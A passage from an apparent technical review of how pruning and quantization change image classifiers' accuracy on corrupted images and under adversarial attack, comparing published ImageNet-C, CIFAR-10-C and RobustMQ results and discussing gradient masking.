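The uncompressed ResNet-50 scores 65.75 per cent under JPEG compression, but Hendrycks and Dietterich's results imply about 53 per cent for theirs, which has nearly the same clean accuracy. The two teams probably tested on different versions of the corrupted images, and the corruptions in Hooker and colleagues' version seem to have been milder. Comparisons within their table still hold, but the extra loss from pruning could be larger on the standard files.

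### Images on which pruned and uncompressed networks disagree

Hooker and colleagues also looked for the clean photographs that pruning affects. For each of the 50,000 validation images, they compared the most common prediction among the 30 uncompressed networks with the most common among the 30 pruned ones. They called an image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if the two predictions differed. Neither prediction had to be correct. At 90 per cent sparsity they found 5,136 PIEs, about a tenth of the images. The loss in clean accuracy corresponds to only about 2,040 images, so much of the change is gains offsetting losses, or one wrong prediction replacing another.

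Part of that count is probably due to chance. Storing the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers lowers clean accuracy by 0.03 points, but Hooker and colleagues still count 2,019 PIEs for it, more than the 1,819 for 30 per cent sparsity. When networks are nearly evenly split on an image, the majority answer can change from one group of 30 networks to another. The paper does not compare two groups of uncompressed networks, which would have measured this background directly. If the background is near 2,000, pruning to 90 per cent accounts for about 3,000 of the PIEs.

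The same caution applies to their test of whole categories, which checked whether accuracy in each of the 1,000 categories had changed relative to the network's overall accuracy. The test would flag about 5 per cent of categories, or 50, by chance. It flagged 58 with 16-bit weights, 68 at 30 per cent sparsity and 637 at 90 per cent. The first two counts are close to chance, while the third is far above it. The categories that did worse than average also lost more than the others gained, so a modest fall in overall accuracy can hide a severe one for a few kinds of object.

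PIEs are difficult even for an uncompressed network, which classifies 39.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 81.2 per cent of other images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs.

| Property noted by volunteers | Share of PIEs | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
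| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Category closely resembles others | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Painting, cartoon or other abstract form | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Corrupted image | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Many PIEs therefore have more than one reasonable label. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a mouse and a desktop computer, all of which are ImageNet categories. A network whose prediction changes from one to another after pruning has not necessarily become worse at recognising objects.

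### Spare capacity and unusual inputs

A network that keeps nearly all its clean accuracy after losing 90 per cent of its weights seems to have had far more weights than it needed. Hooker and colleagues argue that much of this extra capacity is used to classify atypical images and images unlike the training data. Pruning would then remove what the network had learned about rare cases while mostly preserving what it had learned about common ones.

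The noise results and the volunteers' findings on abstract images both fit this view. Hooker and colleagues also test on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen to defeat classifiers. Accuracy there falls from 0.89 per cent for the uncompressed network to 0.36 per cent for the pruned one, so the relative drop of 60 per cent amounts to only about 40 photographs.

JPEG compression and brightening fit the view poorly. If spare weights protected the network against unfamiliar images in general, removing them should cost much more on heavily compressed photographs than on clean ones, and the extra cost is about one point. Frosted-glass blur, which looks like nothing in an ordinary photo collection, has no extra cost at all. The volunteers' answers point the same way, since corrupted images were no more common among PIEs than elsewhere. (Hooker and colleagues nevertheless list image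 corruption among the traits that are over-represented in PIEs, contrary to their own percentages. The category was also loose, as it included black-and-white pictures and pictures with text on them.)

The argument may still hold if compressed and bright photographs are not unusual. ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files taken in all kinds of light, so a network may learn to handle compression and brightness with the same weights it uses for everything else. This is plausible for mild severities but harder to believe for a JPEG quality of 7, and the published averages over five severities do not show whether the extra loss is concentrated there.

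Training time may also explain part of the loss. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) reports that uncompressed networks beat sparse ones on ImageNet-C at severity 1, the only level in that test. Longer training did not help the uncompressed networks, but it improved networks at 95 per cent sparsity on all 19 corruptions. Hooker and colleagues trained all their ImageNet networks for the same 32,000 steps, so some of the loss in their pruned networks could come from too little training rather than too little capacity.

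### How much pruning each corruption allows

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) asked how much a network can be pruned before it loses accuracy on a given kind of image. They define prune potential as the highest sparsity at which the pruned network's error stays within half a percentage point of the uncompressed network's error on the same images. Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they start from a fully trained network and remove weights or filters in repeated cycles of pruning and retraining. Their tests on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C use only severity 3.

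As sparsity rises, the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR images, follows almost the same curve under JPEG compression as on clean images. Under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, its prune potential is close to zero. The same split between JPEG compression and noise appears in Hooker and colleagues' table for a different dataset, network and pruning procedure, so it is less likely to be an accident of one experiment.

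However, prune potential depends on a strict cutoff. A network that loses 0.6 points at every sparsity and one that loses 20 both have a prune potential of zero. The averages therefore need careful interpretation.

| Network and test set | What was removed | Prune potential, clean | Prune potential, mean over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
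| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

ResNet-20 may not be safe at 66 per cent sparsity under every corruption, even though its mean tolerable sparsity is 66.7 per cent. Twelve corruptions that each allow 83 per cent and three that allow no pruning would give nearly the same mean. Tolerable sparsity also depends heavily on the network. VGG16 and WRN16-8 both tolerate 98 per cent on clean images, but under corruption the figure drops by 17 points for VGG16 and barely changes for WRN16-8.

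Liebenwein and colleagues also measure extra loss, which they call "difference in excess error". Averaged over the corruptions, it reaches more than 2 points for ResNet-20 with weight pruning and more than 3 with filter pruning. When they mixed nine of the corruptions into training and retraining, ResNet-20's accuracy under the remaining ones varied less and followed the clean curve more closely as sparsity rose. For some of those remaining corruptions, however, the prune potential was still much lower than on clean images. The nine came from the same four groups as the test corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital), so the improvement may not extend to corruptions outside those groups. They advise against any pruning where images may change in unexpected ways, though their curves would support less strict advice for a camera whose only problem is JPEG compression.

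Some CIFAR experiments find no loss from pruning. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) reports that networks with pruned weights or filters did at least as well on CIFAR-10-C as the originals. The exception was ResNet-164 with pruned channels (the outputs of individual filters), whose scores declined once sparsity reached about 60 per cent. The scores are averages over corruptions, so they don't show whether the results for noise were different.

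### Tests from 2024 to 2026, including vision transformers

Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested pruned ResNet-50s on 100 of the ImageNet categories, with all 15 corruptions at five severities. Their uncompressed network has a clean accuracy of 82.91 per cent and an accuracy of 44.58 per cent under corruption. They compare their own method with three older ones, which differ mainly in how they decide which weights matter. At 90 per cent sparsity, the losses in percentage points are:

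| Method | Clean loss | Loss under corruption | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBD | 1.98 | 4.99 | 3.01 |
| HAP | 2.28 | 5.22 | 2.94 |
| AdaSAP | 10.61 | 13.31 | 2.70 |
| Ueno and colleagues' method | 0.11 | 1.41 | 1.30 |

The three older methods have nearly the same extra loss, close to the 3.25 points in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, though their clean losses range from 2 to 11 points. AdaSAP has by far the lowest accuracy under corruption, but nearly all of that deficit is already present on clean images. The new method has the smallest clean loss and the smallest extra loss, though its inventors ran the comparison. Ueno and colleagues report only averages across the corruptions, so their results don't show whether noise again causes most of the extra loss.

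Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others, have largely replaced networks like ResNet-50 among the best image classifiers. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested one called DeiT-base on ImageNet-C. They set some of its weights to zero from the start of training and kept replacing weak connections with new ones. Three versions of this technique reached accuracies between 54.73 and 55.15 per cent, compared with 54.68 for the uncompressed model. The gain was largest under noise, which did the most harm to Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks. Although only 10 per cent of the transformers' weights were zero, the result suggests that zeros do not by themselves make a network fragile. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Diffenderfer and colleagues in which some pruned networks became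 more robust.

Transformers lose more accuracy at higher sparsities. When Zhang pruned a related model, DeiT-III, and retrained it, clean accuracy stayed within a few points of the original at 70 per cent sparsity but fell by about 20 points at 90 per cent, five times the loss in Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50. For such a model, a raw ImageNet-C score would be a poor measure of corruption robustness unless the clean loss were subtracted first. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) tests two convolutional networks and two vision transformers on 17 sets of distorted images and finds that the smaller models generally changed less under pruning than the larger ones.

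## Pruning methods that keep or raise corruption robustness

Hooker and colleagues used one pruning procedure, so their ResNet-50 may have lost accuracy because of that procedure rather than because it had fewer weights. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) tried six pruning methods and found that some produce small networks with about the same accuracy as the uncompressed model on clean images and equal or better accuracy on corrupted ones. They call such a network a CARD, for "compact, accurate and robust deep neural network".

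Their main comparison covers five networks at sparsities from 50 to 95 per cent, with five training runs each. They measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and corruption robustness on CIFAR-10-C.

### Fine-tuning, gradual pruning and rewinding

The two traditional methods in the comparison are fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning. Fine-tuning prunes a trained network, then retrains it briefly at a low learning rate. Gradual magnitude pruning, which Hooker and colleagues used, raises the sparsity step by step during training.

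Two other methods, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding, come from the lottery ticket hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could reach the same accuracy if it were trained alone from those starting weights. Weight rewinding looks for this subnetwork by training the whole network, deleting the smallest weights, resetting the remaining ones to their values at or near the start of training, and training again. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, which begins with large steps and ends with small ones.

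Suppose that a weight is 0.15 early in training and 0.80 at the end, and that it survives pruning. The three methods that retrain a finished network treat it differently:

| Method | Value at the start of retraining | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 | low |
| Weight rewinding | 0.15 | high, then falling |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 0.80 | high, then falling |

With a low learning rate, the remaining weights can adjust only slightly after the others are removed. Both forms of rewinding allow much larger changes but take more computing time. Engineers usually repeat the cycle, removing a modest share of the weights each time. If each cycle removes a fifth of the remaining weights, the network passes 95 per cent sparsity after 14 cycles (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). That requires 15 training runs, including the first.

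### Selecting a subnetwork of random weights

Edge-popup and biprop start from a large random network and learn which connections to keep, without ever training the weights. There are 184,756 ways to keep ten of 20 connections, and a real network has millions of connections, so a useful classifier may exist among the possible selections.

Edge-popup gives every connection a score. On each forward pass, the network uses only the connections with the highest scores, for instance the top 5 per cent of each layer. The training program then updates the scores and leaves the weights alone. For a connection with weight w that runs from unit a to unit b, the basic update is:

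new score = old score − η · g · w · z

Here z is the output of unit a, g is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of unit b, and η is the learning rate. The connection contributes w · z to unit b. If g is negative, more input to b would reduce the loss, so the score of a connection with a positive contribution rises. With η = 0.1, g = −0.5, w = 0.3 and z = 2, the score rises by 0.03. Unused connections also receive score updates, so a connection can enter the subnetwork late in training and replace another.

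Biprop also learns scores, but it adds one-bit quantization. It replaces each selected weight in a layer with +α or −α, keeping the weight's sign, where α is the average magnitude of the layer's selected weights. If the selected weights are 0.8 and −0.4, α is 0.6 and the layer uses 0.6 and −0.6. The device then stores one bit for each selected weight, the positions of those weights, and one α for each layer.

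### Which methods produced robust networks

Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning failed to produce CARDs, but the lottery-ticket methods succeeded, even with binary weights. Diffenderfer and colleagues class edge-popup and biprop as lottery-ticket methods because both search for a good subnetwork in a random network. Some of the pruned networks were slightly less accurate than the uncompressed model on clean images.

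The binary networks' robustness is surprising because they lose both weights and precision. Extra experiments with edge-popup in the supplement to *A Winning Hand* indicate that the method's robustness comes partly from the binary weights and partly from the way it selects connections. The binary weights may help because they are too coarse to fit fine peculiarities of the training images.

The comparison is good evidence that pruning does not always harm corruption robustness, since a few successful networks are enough to show this. It is weaker evidence about why the methods differ. Repeated rewinding involves far more training than gradual pruning, and *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* found that longer training improves very sparse networks on corrupted images. Extra training could therefore explain part of rewinding's advantage. It is less likely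 to explain the results of edge-popup and biprop, which need no repeated cycles.

Repeated cycles of pruning and retraining do not guarantee robustness either. Liebenwein and colleagues used such cycles, yet their ResNet-20 had almost no prune potential under noise. However, a network with little prune potential under noise can still match the uncompressed model on average across all corruptions.

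### The Fourier sensitivity test

Diffenderfer and colleagues examined which kinds of image changes a pruned network tolerates, using a test from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). The test treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. JPEG compression also splits images into wave patterns, but it does so in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels rather than across the whole image.

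The tester picks one frequency and makes an image U that contains only that wave, scaled so that the squares of its values add up to one. The test image is then

X′ = X + r · v · U

where X is the original, v sets the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The tester adds the wave to many images and records the classifier's error rate. Repeating this for every frequency gives a grid of error rates, which the tester draws as a heat map with the lowest frequency in the centre. A bright spot marks a wave that causes many errors.

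The grid for a CIFAR image has 32 by 32 positions, but most come in pairs that describe the same wave, which leaves 514 different waves. Yin and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so a full map takes about half a million classifications. They used a strength v of 4, which, spread over the 1,024 pixels of a colour channel, gives a typical change of 4/32 = 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 32 of the 255 levels. At the highest frequency, neighbouring pixels move by 0.125 in opposite directions, like a faint chessboard laid over the picture.

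At the lowest frequency the wave is flat, so every pixel in a channel moves by 0.125 in the same direction. When all three colour channels move up together, the picture becomes brighter, by an amount between severities 2 and 3 of the CIFAR brightness corruption. But the sign r is random for each channel, so three times out of four the test also changes the colours. The benchmark's brightness corruption also differs from a flat shift, because it raises a pixel's colour levels in proportion and clips the brightest ones. The centre of the heat map is therefore a fair guide to brightness shifts, but they still need to be tested directly.

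The link with JPEG compression is looser. JPEG mainly removes high frequencies, whereas the test adds them. A network that ignores fine detail should handle both, but one that copes with missing detail may still mistake an added pattern for a texture it has learned. Gaussian noise adds energy at all frequencies, including high ones, which may help explain why Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks lost so much more accuracy under noise than under JPEG compression. JPEG also creates edges between blocks, which no single wave in the test reproduces.

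In Yin and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. Training on images with Gaussian noise made it much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. On images with noise of only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier's error rate was less than half that of the noise-trained one. A method that helps with noise can therefore make a classifier less robust to changes that cover the whole picture, such as fog.

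A heat map cannot predict accuracy under every corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The classifier became more robust to low-frequency waves but much less accurate on fog, scoring 46.3 per cent at severity 5, compared with 74.3 for the ordinary classifier. The fog corruption has a structure that random noise lacks, even when the frequencies match.

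In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured a model's sensitivity to different frequencies using its gradient with respect to the image. They found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. The heat maps of a pruned CIFAR network and a pruned ImageNet network may therefore look quite different.

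### An ensemble of pruned networks

Because pruned networks are small, a device can hold several. At 95 per cent sparsity, twenty networks have as many non-zero weights as one uncompressed network. Diffenderfer and colleagues combined pruned networks into an ensemble called a CARD-Deck. A gating module compares the frequency content of the test images with that of the members' training data and selects the members that match best. This requires no labels, so the gate can adapt after deployment.

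The ensemble reached 92.75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 71.3 per cent on CIFAR-100-C, both records in 2021. It saves proportionally less computing time than memory, because every member the gate selects has to process the image, and irregularly placed zero weights do not speed up an ordinary processor.

The table shows accuracies in per cent, and all four pruned entries have a sparsity of 95 per cent. AugMix, PRIME and NoisyMix are methods that alter the training images; AugMix, for example, blends several randomly altered copies of each image. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists nearly the same figures for the ensemble.

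| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned ensemble | 96.56 | 92.78 | 79.93 | 71.08 |
| NoisyMix, WideResNet-28-4 | 96.73 | 92.78 | – | – |
| Single pruned network, learning-rate rewinding | 96.66 | 90.94 | 78.41 | 66.45 |
| Pruned ensemble, binary weights | 95.09 | 90.15 | 78.50 | 69.09 |
| AugMix, ResNeXt-29 | 95.83 | 89.09 | 78.90 | 65.14 |
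| PRIME, ResNet-18 | 93.06 | 89.05 | 77.60 | 68.28 |
| AugMix, WideResNet-40-2 | 95.08 | 88.82 | 76.28 | 64.11 |
| Single pruned network, binary weights | 94.87 | 88.32 | 77.69 | 65.26 |
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 73.46 | – | – |

As of August 2025, the pruned ensemble was tied for first place in RobustBench's full CIFAR-10-C ranking with NoisyMix, a 2022 method that needs only one network. On CIFAR-100-C, the ensemble had the highest score among the models available for download in May 2026. The ranking has changed little since 2022, which may be due as much to a lack of new entries as to a lack of better methods.

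Most of the gain over ordinary training comes from AugMix, which alters the training images. The uncompressed AugMix networks score more than 15 points above the ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C. The single network pruned with learning-rate rewinding was also trained with AugMix, and it scores only 1.85 points above the better of the two uncompressed AugMix networks. Even this difference is hard to attribute to pruning, because the pruned network uses a different architecture, WideResNet-18-2, and the ranking includes no uncompressed version of it. The table does show that a network with 95 per cent of its weights at zero can compete with the best uncompressed networks.

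All these scores are averages over the corruptions. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues also keep a file with separate results for each corruption and severity, which is useful for choosing a model for compressed photographs.

### Why a robust subnetwork can exist

Diffenderfer and colleagues offer theoretical support for the existence of accurate and robust subnetworks in random networks. The target is a network that is already accurate and robust, with a known number of layers and weights of limited size. With high probability, a much wider random network with twice as many layers contains a subnetwork whose outputs are within a small distance ε of the target's for every input in a bounded region. Results of this kind cover fully connected layers with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and extend to binary weights.

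Robustness follows because the bound also holds for corrupted images, such as foggy or compressed photographs, whose pixel values stay within the same fixed limits as those of clean images. If every logit changes by at most ε, the subnetwork gives the same answer as the target wherever the target's two highest logits differ by more than 2ε. For example, if those logits are 6.0 for "cat" and 5.5 for "dog", and ε = 0.2, the subnetwork gives "cat" at least 5.8 and "dog" at most 5.7, so it still answers "cat". Its accuracy under fog is therefore at least the share of foggy images that the target classifies correctly with a margin above 2ε.

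The theorem assumes that a robust target exists, and it requires a wider random network for smaller ε. It does not guarantee that edge-popup or biprop will find the right subnetwork, and it does not cover rewinding, which trains the weights. It also explains only how a subnetwork can match the target, so there must be another reason when a pruned network outperforms the uncompressed one.

### Large starting networks and small images

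The need for a wide starting network also reduces how much these methods save in practice. WideResNet-18-2 is about twice as wide as an ordinary ResNet-18, so each layer has about twice as many inputs and outputs, and the network has roughly four times as many weights. At 95 per cent sparsity, it keeps a twentieth of those weights, or about a fifth of the number in an ordinary ResNet-18. The saving is still substantial, but the developer must first train the large network, and with rewinding must train it many times.

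Diffenderfer and colleagues experimented only on CIFAR images, not ImageNet, so their results do not directly contradict Hooker and colleagues'. The WideResNets in these tests probably have far more weights than are needed to separate CIFAR-10's ten categories. A ResNet-50 classifying 1,000 ImageNet categories has fewer spare weights and might lose robustness at 90 per cent sparsity even with rewinding. Testing this would require applying both pruning methods to the same network at the same sparsity and evaluating the results on the same ImageNet-C files.

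The ImageNet-C models that Croce and colleagues offered for download in May 2026 include no pruned network. The most accurate on corrupted images is DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, at 67.55 per cent, followed by the smaller DeiT-Small at 62.91. Both come from *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*. DeiT-Small is 1.62 points less accurate than DeiT-Base on clean images and 4.64 points less accurate on corrupted ones, so the gap widens by about 3 points under corruption, though DeiT-Small was small from the start, not made smaller by pruning. The best ResNet-50 reaches 53.28 per cent on corrupted images, compared with 39.48 for one with ordinary training.

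The ranking depends on details of the test. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues removed an unnecessary resizing step from their ImageNet evaluation, and the top two models changed places. They also added a second test set, ImageNet-3DCC, which uses scene geometry to make more realistic corruptions. Its twelve corruptions include low light, which ImageNet-C's brightness test leaves out, and H.265 video compression. Models are still ranked by their ImageNet-C results.

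High scores on ImageNet-C may also have become less informative. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge web image collections used to train recent models contain blur and JPEG artifacts, so a good score no longer shows that such a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Familiarity with these artifacts is an advantage in a classifier meant for compressed photographs, but a pruned copy would still need its own test, since pruning could remove part of what the model had learned about them.

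## Quantized ImageNet classifiers under corruption and under attack

Quantizing a network, which rounds its weights, may make it fail on different photographs than removing weights does. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao and colleagues quantized four ImageNet classifiers to between 2 and 8 bits and tested them on common corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes in the software that loads the images. With fewer bits, the models were less accurate on corrupted images but mostly more accurate under attack. The gain under attack needs checking, because rounding can make an attack fail without making the network safer.

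### Three ways of training with rounding

The four networks are ResNet-18, ResNet-50, RegNetX-600M and MobileNetV2. The last two suit small devices. For each network, Xiao and colleagues started from a single full-precision model and trained it further on ImageNet with weights and activations rounded to 2, 4, 6 or 8 bits. They used three quantization-aware training methods, which differ mainly in how they choose the allowed values.

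DoReFa clips every activation to the range from 0 to 1 and rounds it to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. With 2 bits the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an activation of 0.45 becomes 0.333 and one of 1.7 becomes 1. With 8 bits, 0.45 becomes 0.451. PACT learns the upper end of the activation range during training and uses DoReFa's weight rounding. LSQ learns the distance between levels for both weights and activations.

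Twelve of the 48 combinations failed to train properly. ResNet-18 with 2-bit PACT, for example, reached a clean accuracy of only 2.61 per cent. No 2-bit version of RegNetX-600M or MobileNetV2 trained properly, so the benchmark's 2-bit results come only from ResNet-18 with DoReFa, ResNet-18 with LSQ and ResNet-50 with LSQ.

The quantized models also had more training than the originals. Of the 36 that worked, 22 have higher clean accuracy than their full-precision originals, and the extra training is a more likely cause than the rounding. A fair control would be a full-precision copy trained for as long as the quantized models, like the one in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, but the benchmark's tables don't include one.

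### Accuracy under brightening and JPEG compression

The table shows ResNet-18 with DoReFa. The accuracies are percentages from Xiao and colleagues, and the relative drops follow from them.

| Bit width | Clean | Brightness | JPEG | Mean of 15 corruptions | Relative drop, brightness | Relative drop, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full precision) | 71.06 | 60.05 | 45.77 | 32.78 | 15.5% | 35.6% |
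| 8 | 71.51 | 60.20 | 45.65 | 31.70 | 15.8% | 36.2% |
| 6 | 71.15 | 60.10 | 45.46 | 31.79 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| 4 | 70.60 | 59.41 | 44.85 | 30.88 | 15.8% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 62.31 | 50.16 | 35.58 | 23.30 | 19.5% | 42.9% |

Quantizing the network to as few as 4 bits lowers its accuracy by less than a point under either brightness shifts or JPEG compression. At 2 bits, it loses about ten points under each, and the relative drop rises from 15.5 to 19.5 per cent for brightness and from 35.6 to 42.9 per cent for JPEG compression.

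Much of that rise comes from the 2-bit network's lower clean accuracy. JPEG compression lowers the full-precision network's accuracy by 25.29 points. The same loss from the 2-bit network's clean accuracy of 62.31 per cent would be a relative drop of 40.6 per cent. That accounts for 5.0 of the 7.3 percentage points by which the relative drop grows.

The extra loss, which is the loss under corruption minus the clean loss, avoids this problem. At 2 bits, the clean loss is 8.75 points, and the extra loss is 1.14 points for brightness and 1.44 for JPEG compression. Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 had similar extra losses at 90 per cent sparsity (1.29 and 1.10), though its clean accuracy had fallen only half as much.

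Under the three kinds of noise, pruning to 90 per cent sparsity causes 8 to 13 points of extra loss, whereas 2-bit quantization causes less than 2. Part of the reason may be that ResNet-18 has little accuracy to lose under noise. With impulse noise, it classifies only 19.76 per cent of images correctly at full precision and 9.26 per cent at 2 bits. Pixelation causes the largest extra loss at 2 bits (3.39 points), followed by fog and low contrast.

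At 4 bits, clean accuracy is only 0.46 points below full precision, so it is easier to see which corruptions reduce accuracy most. The network loses 3.66 points under defocus blur, 3.26 under pixelation and 3.19 under low contrast, compared with 0.92 under JPEG compression and 0.64 under brightening. Testing a 4-bit model only on compressed and bright photographs would therefore miss the largest losses.

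All 36 quantized models have a lower mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions than their full-precision originals, including the 22 that are more accurate on clean images. ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-18, but 2-bit quantization with LSQ lowers its accuracy more, by 6.80 points on clean images and 10.73 under corruption, compared with 5.09 and 6.36 for ResNet-18.

Brightness does the least damage to every network. Impulse noise does the most damage to three of them, and frosted-glass blur does the most to MobileNetV2. *RobustMQ* reports that impulse noise lowers the accuracy of the quantized ResNet-18s by an average of 76.32 per cent relative to their clean accuracy. A shorter version of the study, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the decrease as about 50 per cent, but this figure seems to be in percentage points.

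### Predictions that change from frame to frame

Xiao and colleagues also used ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences in which a photograph changes gradually over 30 or more frames. They counted how often the predicted category changed from one frame to the next. As brightness varied, the full-precision ResNet-18's prediction changed in 3.9 per cent of steps, compared with 4.6 per cent for the DoReFa version at 8 bits, 10.5 per cent at 4 bits and 23.3 per cent at 2 bits.

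The 4-bit model is therefore almost as accurate as the original on brightened photographs but changes its prediction nearly three times as often. Rounding could explain this. 2-bit DoReFa has only four activation levels, so it rounds 0.49 to 0.333 and 0.51 to 0.667, and a slight change in the picture can move an activation by a third of its whole range. For a camera that labels a video stream, the changing predictions may be a bigger problem than the loss of accuracy.

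### Attack results

Xiao and colleagues set three limits on the size of the attacks' alterations. These results are for ResNet-18 with DoReFa at the smallest limit, which is 0.5/255 for FGSM and the version of PGD shown here. An image counts as correct in the worst-case column only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack: FGSM, three versions of PGD and AutoAttack.

| Bit width | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Worst case |
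|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full precision) | 71.06 | 26.36 | 13.96 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 71.51 | 25.79 | 13.03 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 71.15 | 26.06 | 13.57 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 70.60 | 31.50 | 19.39 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 62.31 | 37.66 | 26.61 | 5.55 |

Quantizing this network from full precision to 2 bits raises its measured accuracy under FGSM attack by 11.3 points but lowers its accuracy under JPEG compression by 10.2 points. This rise in FGSM accuracy begins at 4 bits, and the 6-bit and 8-bit models do about as well under attack as the original. Across all four architectures, 35 of the 36 quantized models have a higher worst-case accuracy than their full-precision originals.

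Even so, the 2-bit network fails on more than 94 per cent of images in the worst case, with alterations limited to 0.5/255, or half of one colour level. An ordinary image file can't hold such a small change, so an attacker would have to feed the altered numbers straight into the network. Xiao and colleagues report in the shorter paper that worst-case accuracy drops to 0 at medium and large limits. Quantization therefore doesn't protect against the larger changes that an attacker could save in a file.

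It is also hard to attribute the results for the two largest networks in the comparison to rounding alone. ResNet-50's worst-case accuracy rises from 3.01 per cent at full precision to 6.12 per cent with 8-bit DoReFa, although 256 levels are fine enough to preserve nearly every activation. ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy barely changes at 8 bits. The extra training may have contributed to ResNet-50's gain.

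### How rounding can mislead an attack

FGSM and PGD rely on gradients, but rounding is flat between jumps, so its slope there is zero. In 2-bit DoReFa, for example, activations of 0.45 and 0.46 both become 1/3, and the gradient does not reflect that raising the activation to 0.51 would raise the output to 2/3. Training has the same problem, and the usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if its slope were 1. An attacker can also use this estimator, but the resulting gradient is only an approximation and can point the wrong way.

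*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a condition where a network's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial alterations. The alterations still exist, and an attacker can find them using a different search method.

*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reported this problem before *RobustMQ* appeared. Networks with binary weights looked much more robust than full-precision ones, even when the attack restarted from 20 random points. But they failed a set of checks for gradient masking, and the paper concludes that their robustness was fake.

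Quantizing the activations seems to matter more than quantizing the weights. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) compares CW, an attack that uses gradients, with ZOO, one that does not. On a full-precision network the two perform almost equally well. On networks with quantized weights and activations, ZOO fails more often, but when it succeeds it needs much smaller alterations than CW. By following the gradients, CW therefore missed small alterations that would have worked. Networks with only quantized weights showed no apparent gain in robustness. Xiao and colleagues quantize both, so their models are of the kind in which masking occurs.

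*Defensive Quantization* (2019) uses another check for masking. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who transfers altered images prepared on a different model. A 2-bit ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 failed this check, with accuracy of 71.03 per cent against the attacker with full access and 61.57 per cent against transferred images. This network used a Tanh function before rounding. A version with ReLU6, which clips activations to the range from 0 to 6, scored 48.90 per cent against full access and 59.44 per cent against transferred images. It showed no sign of masking and was slightly less robust than the full-precision network. The paper concludes that simple quantization makes adversarial robustness worse. This contradicts *RobustMQ*, but the result is for adversarially trained networks on small images.

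*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) also describes the resistance of heavily quantized networks to gradient attacks as a false sense of security. It adds that alterations prepared on a full-precision model often have a higher success rate against a quantized target than against a full-precision one. The paper is about language models on small devices and makes the point in general terms, so it doesn't establish whether this holds for ImageNet classifiers.

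*RobustMQ* has a safeguard in AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a method that doesn't use gradients. The 2-bit network still leads by 4.25 points in the worst case. But searching without gradients is usually less efficient, so Square Attack may miss alterations that a good gradient would reveal. Like any accuracy under attack, the worst-case score is an upper bound on robustness, although Xiao and colleagues call it a lower bound.

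Their LSQ results are a further warning. The table shows how many points the 2-bit ResNet-18s gain over the full-precision model on each test.

| Method | FGSM | PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReFa | +11.30 | +12.65 | +4.25 |
| LSQ | +20.49 | +19.05 | +2.43 |

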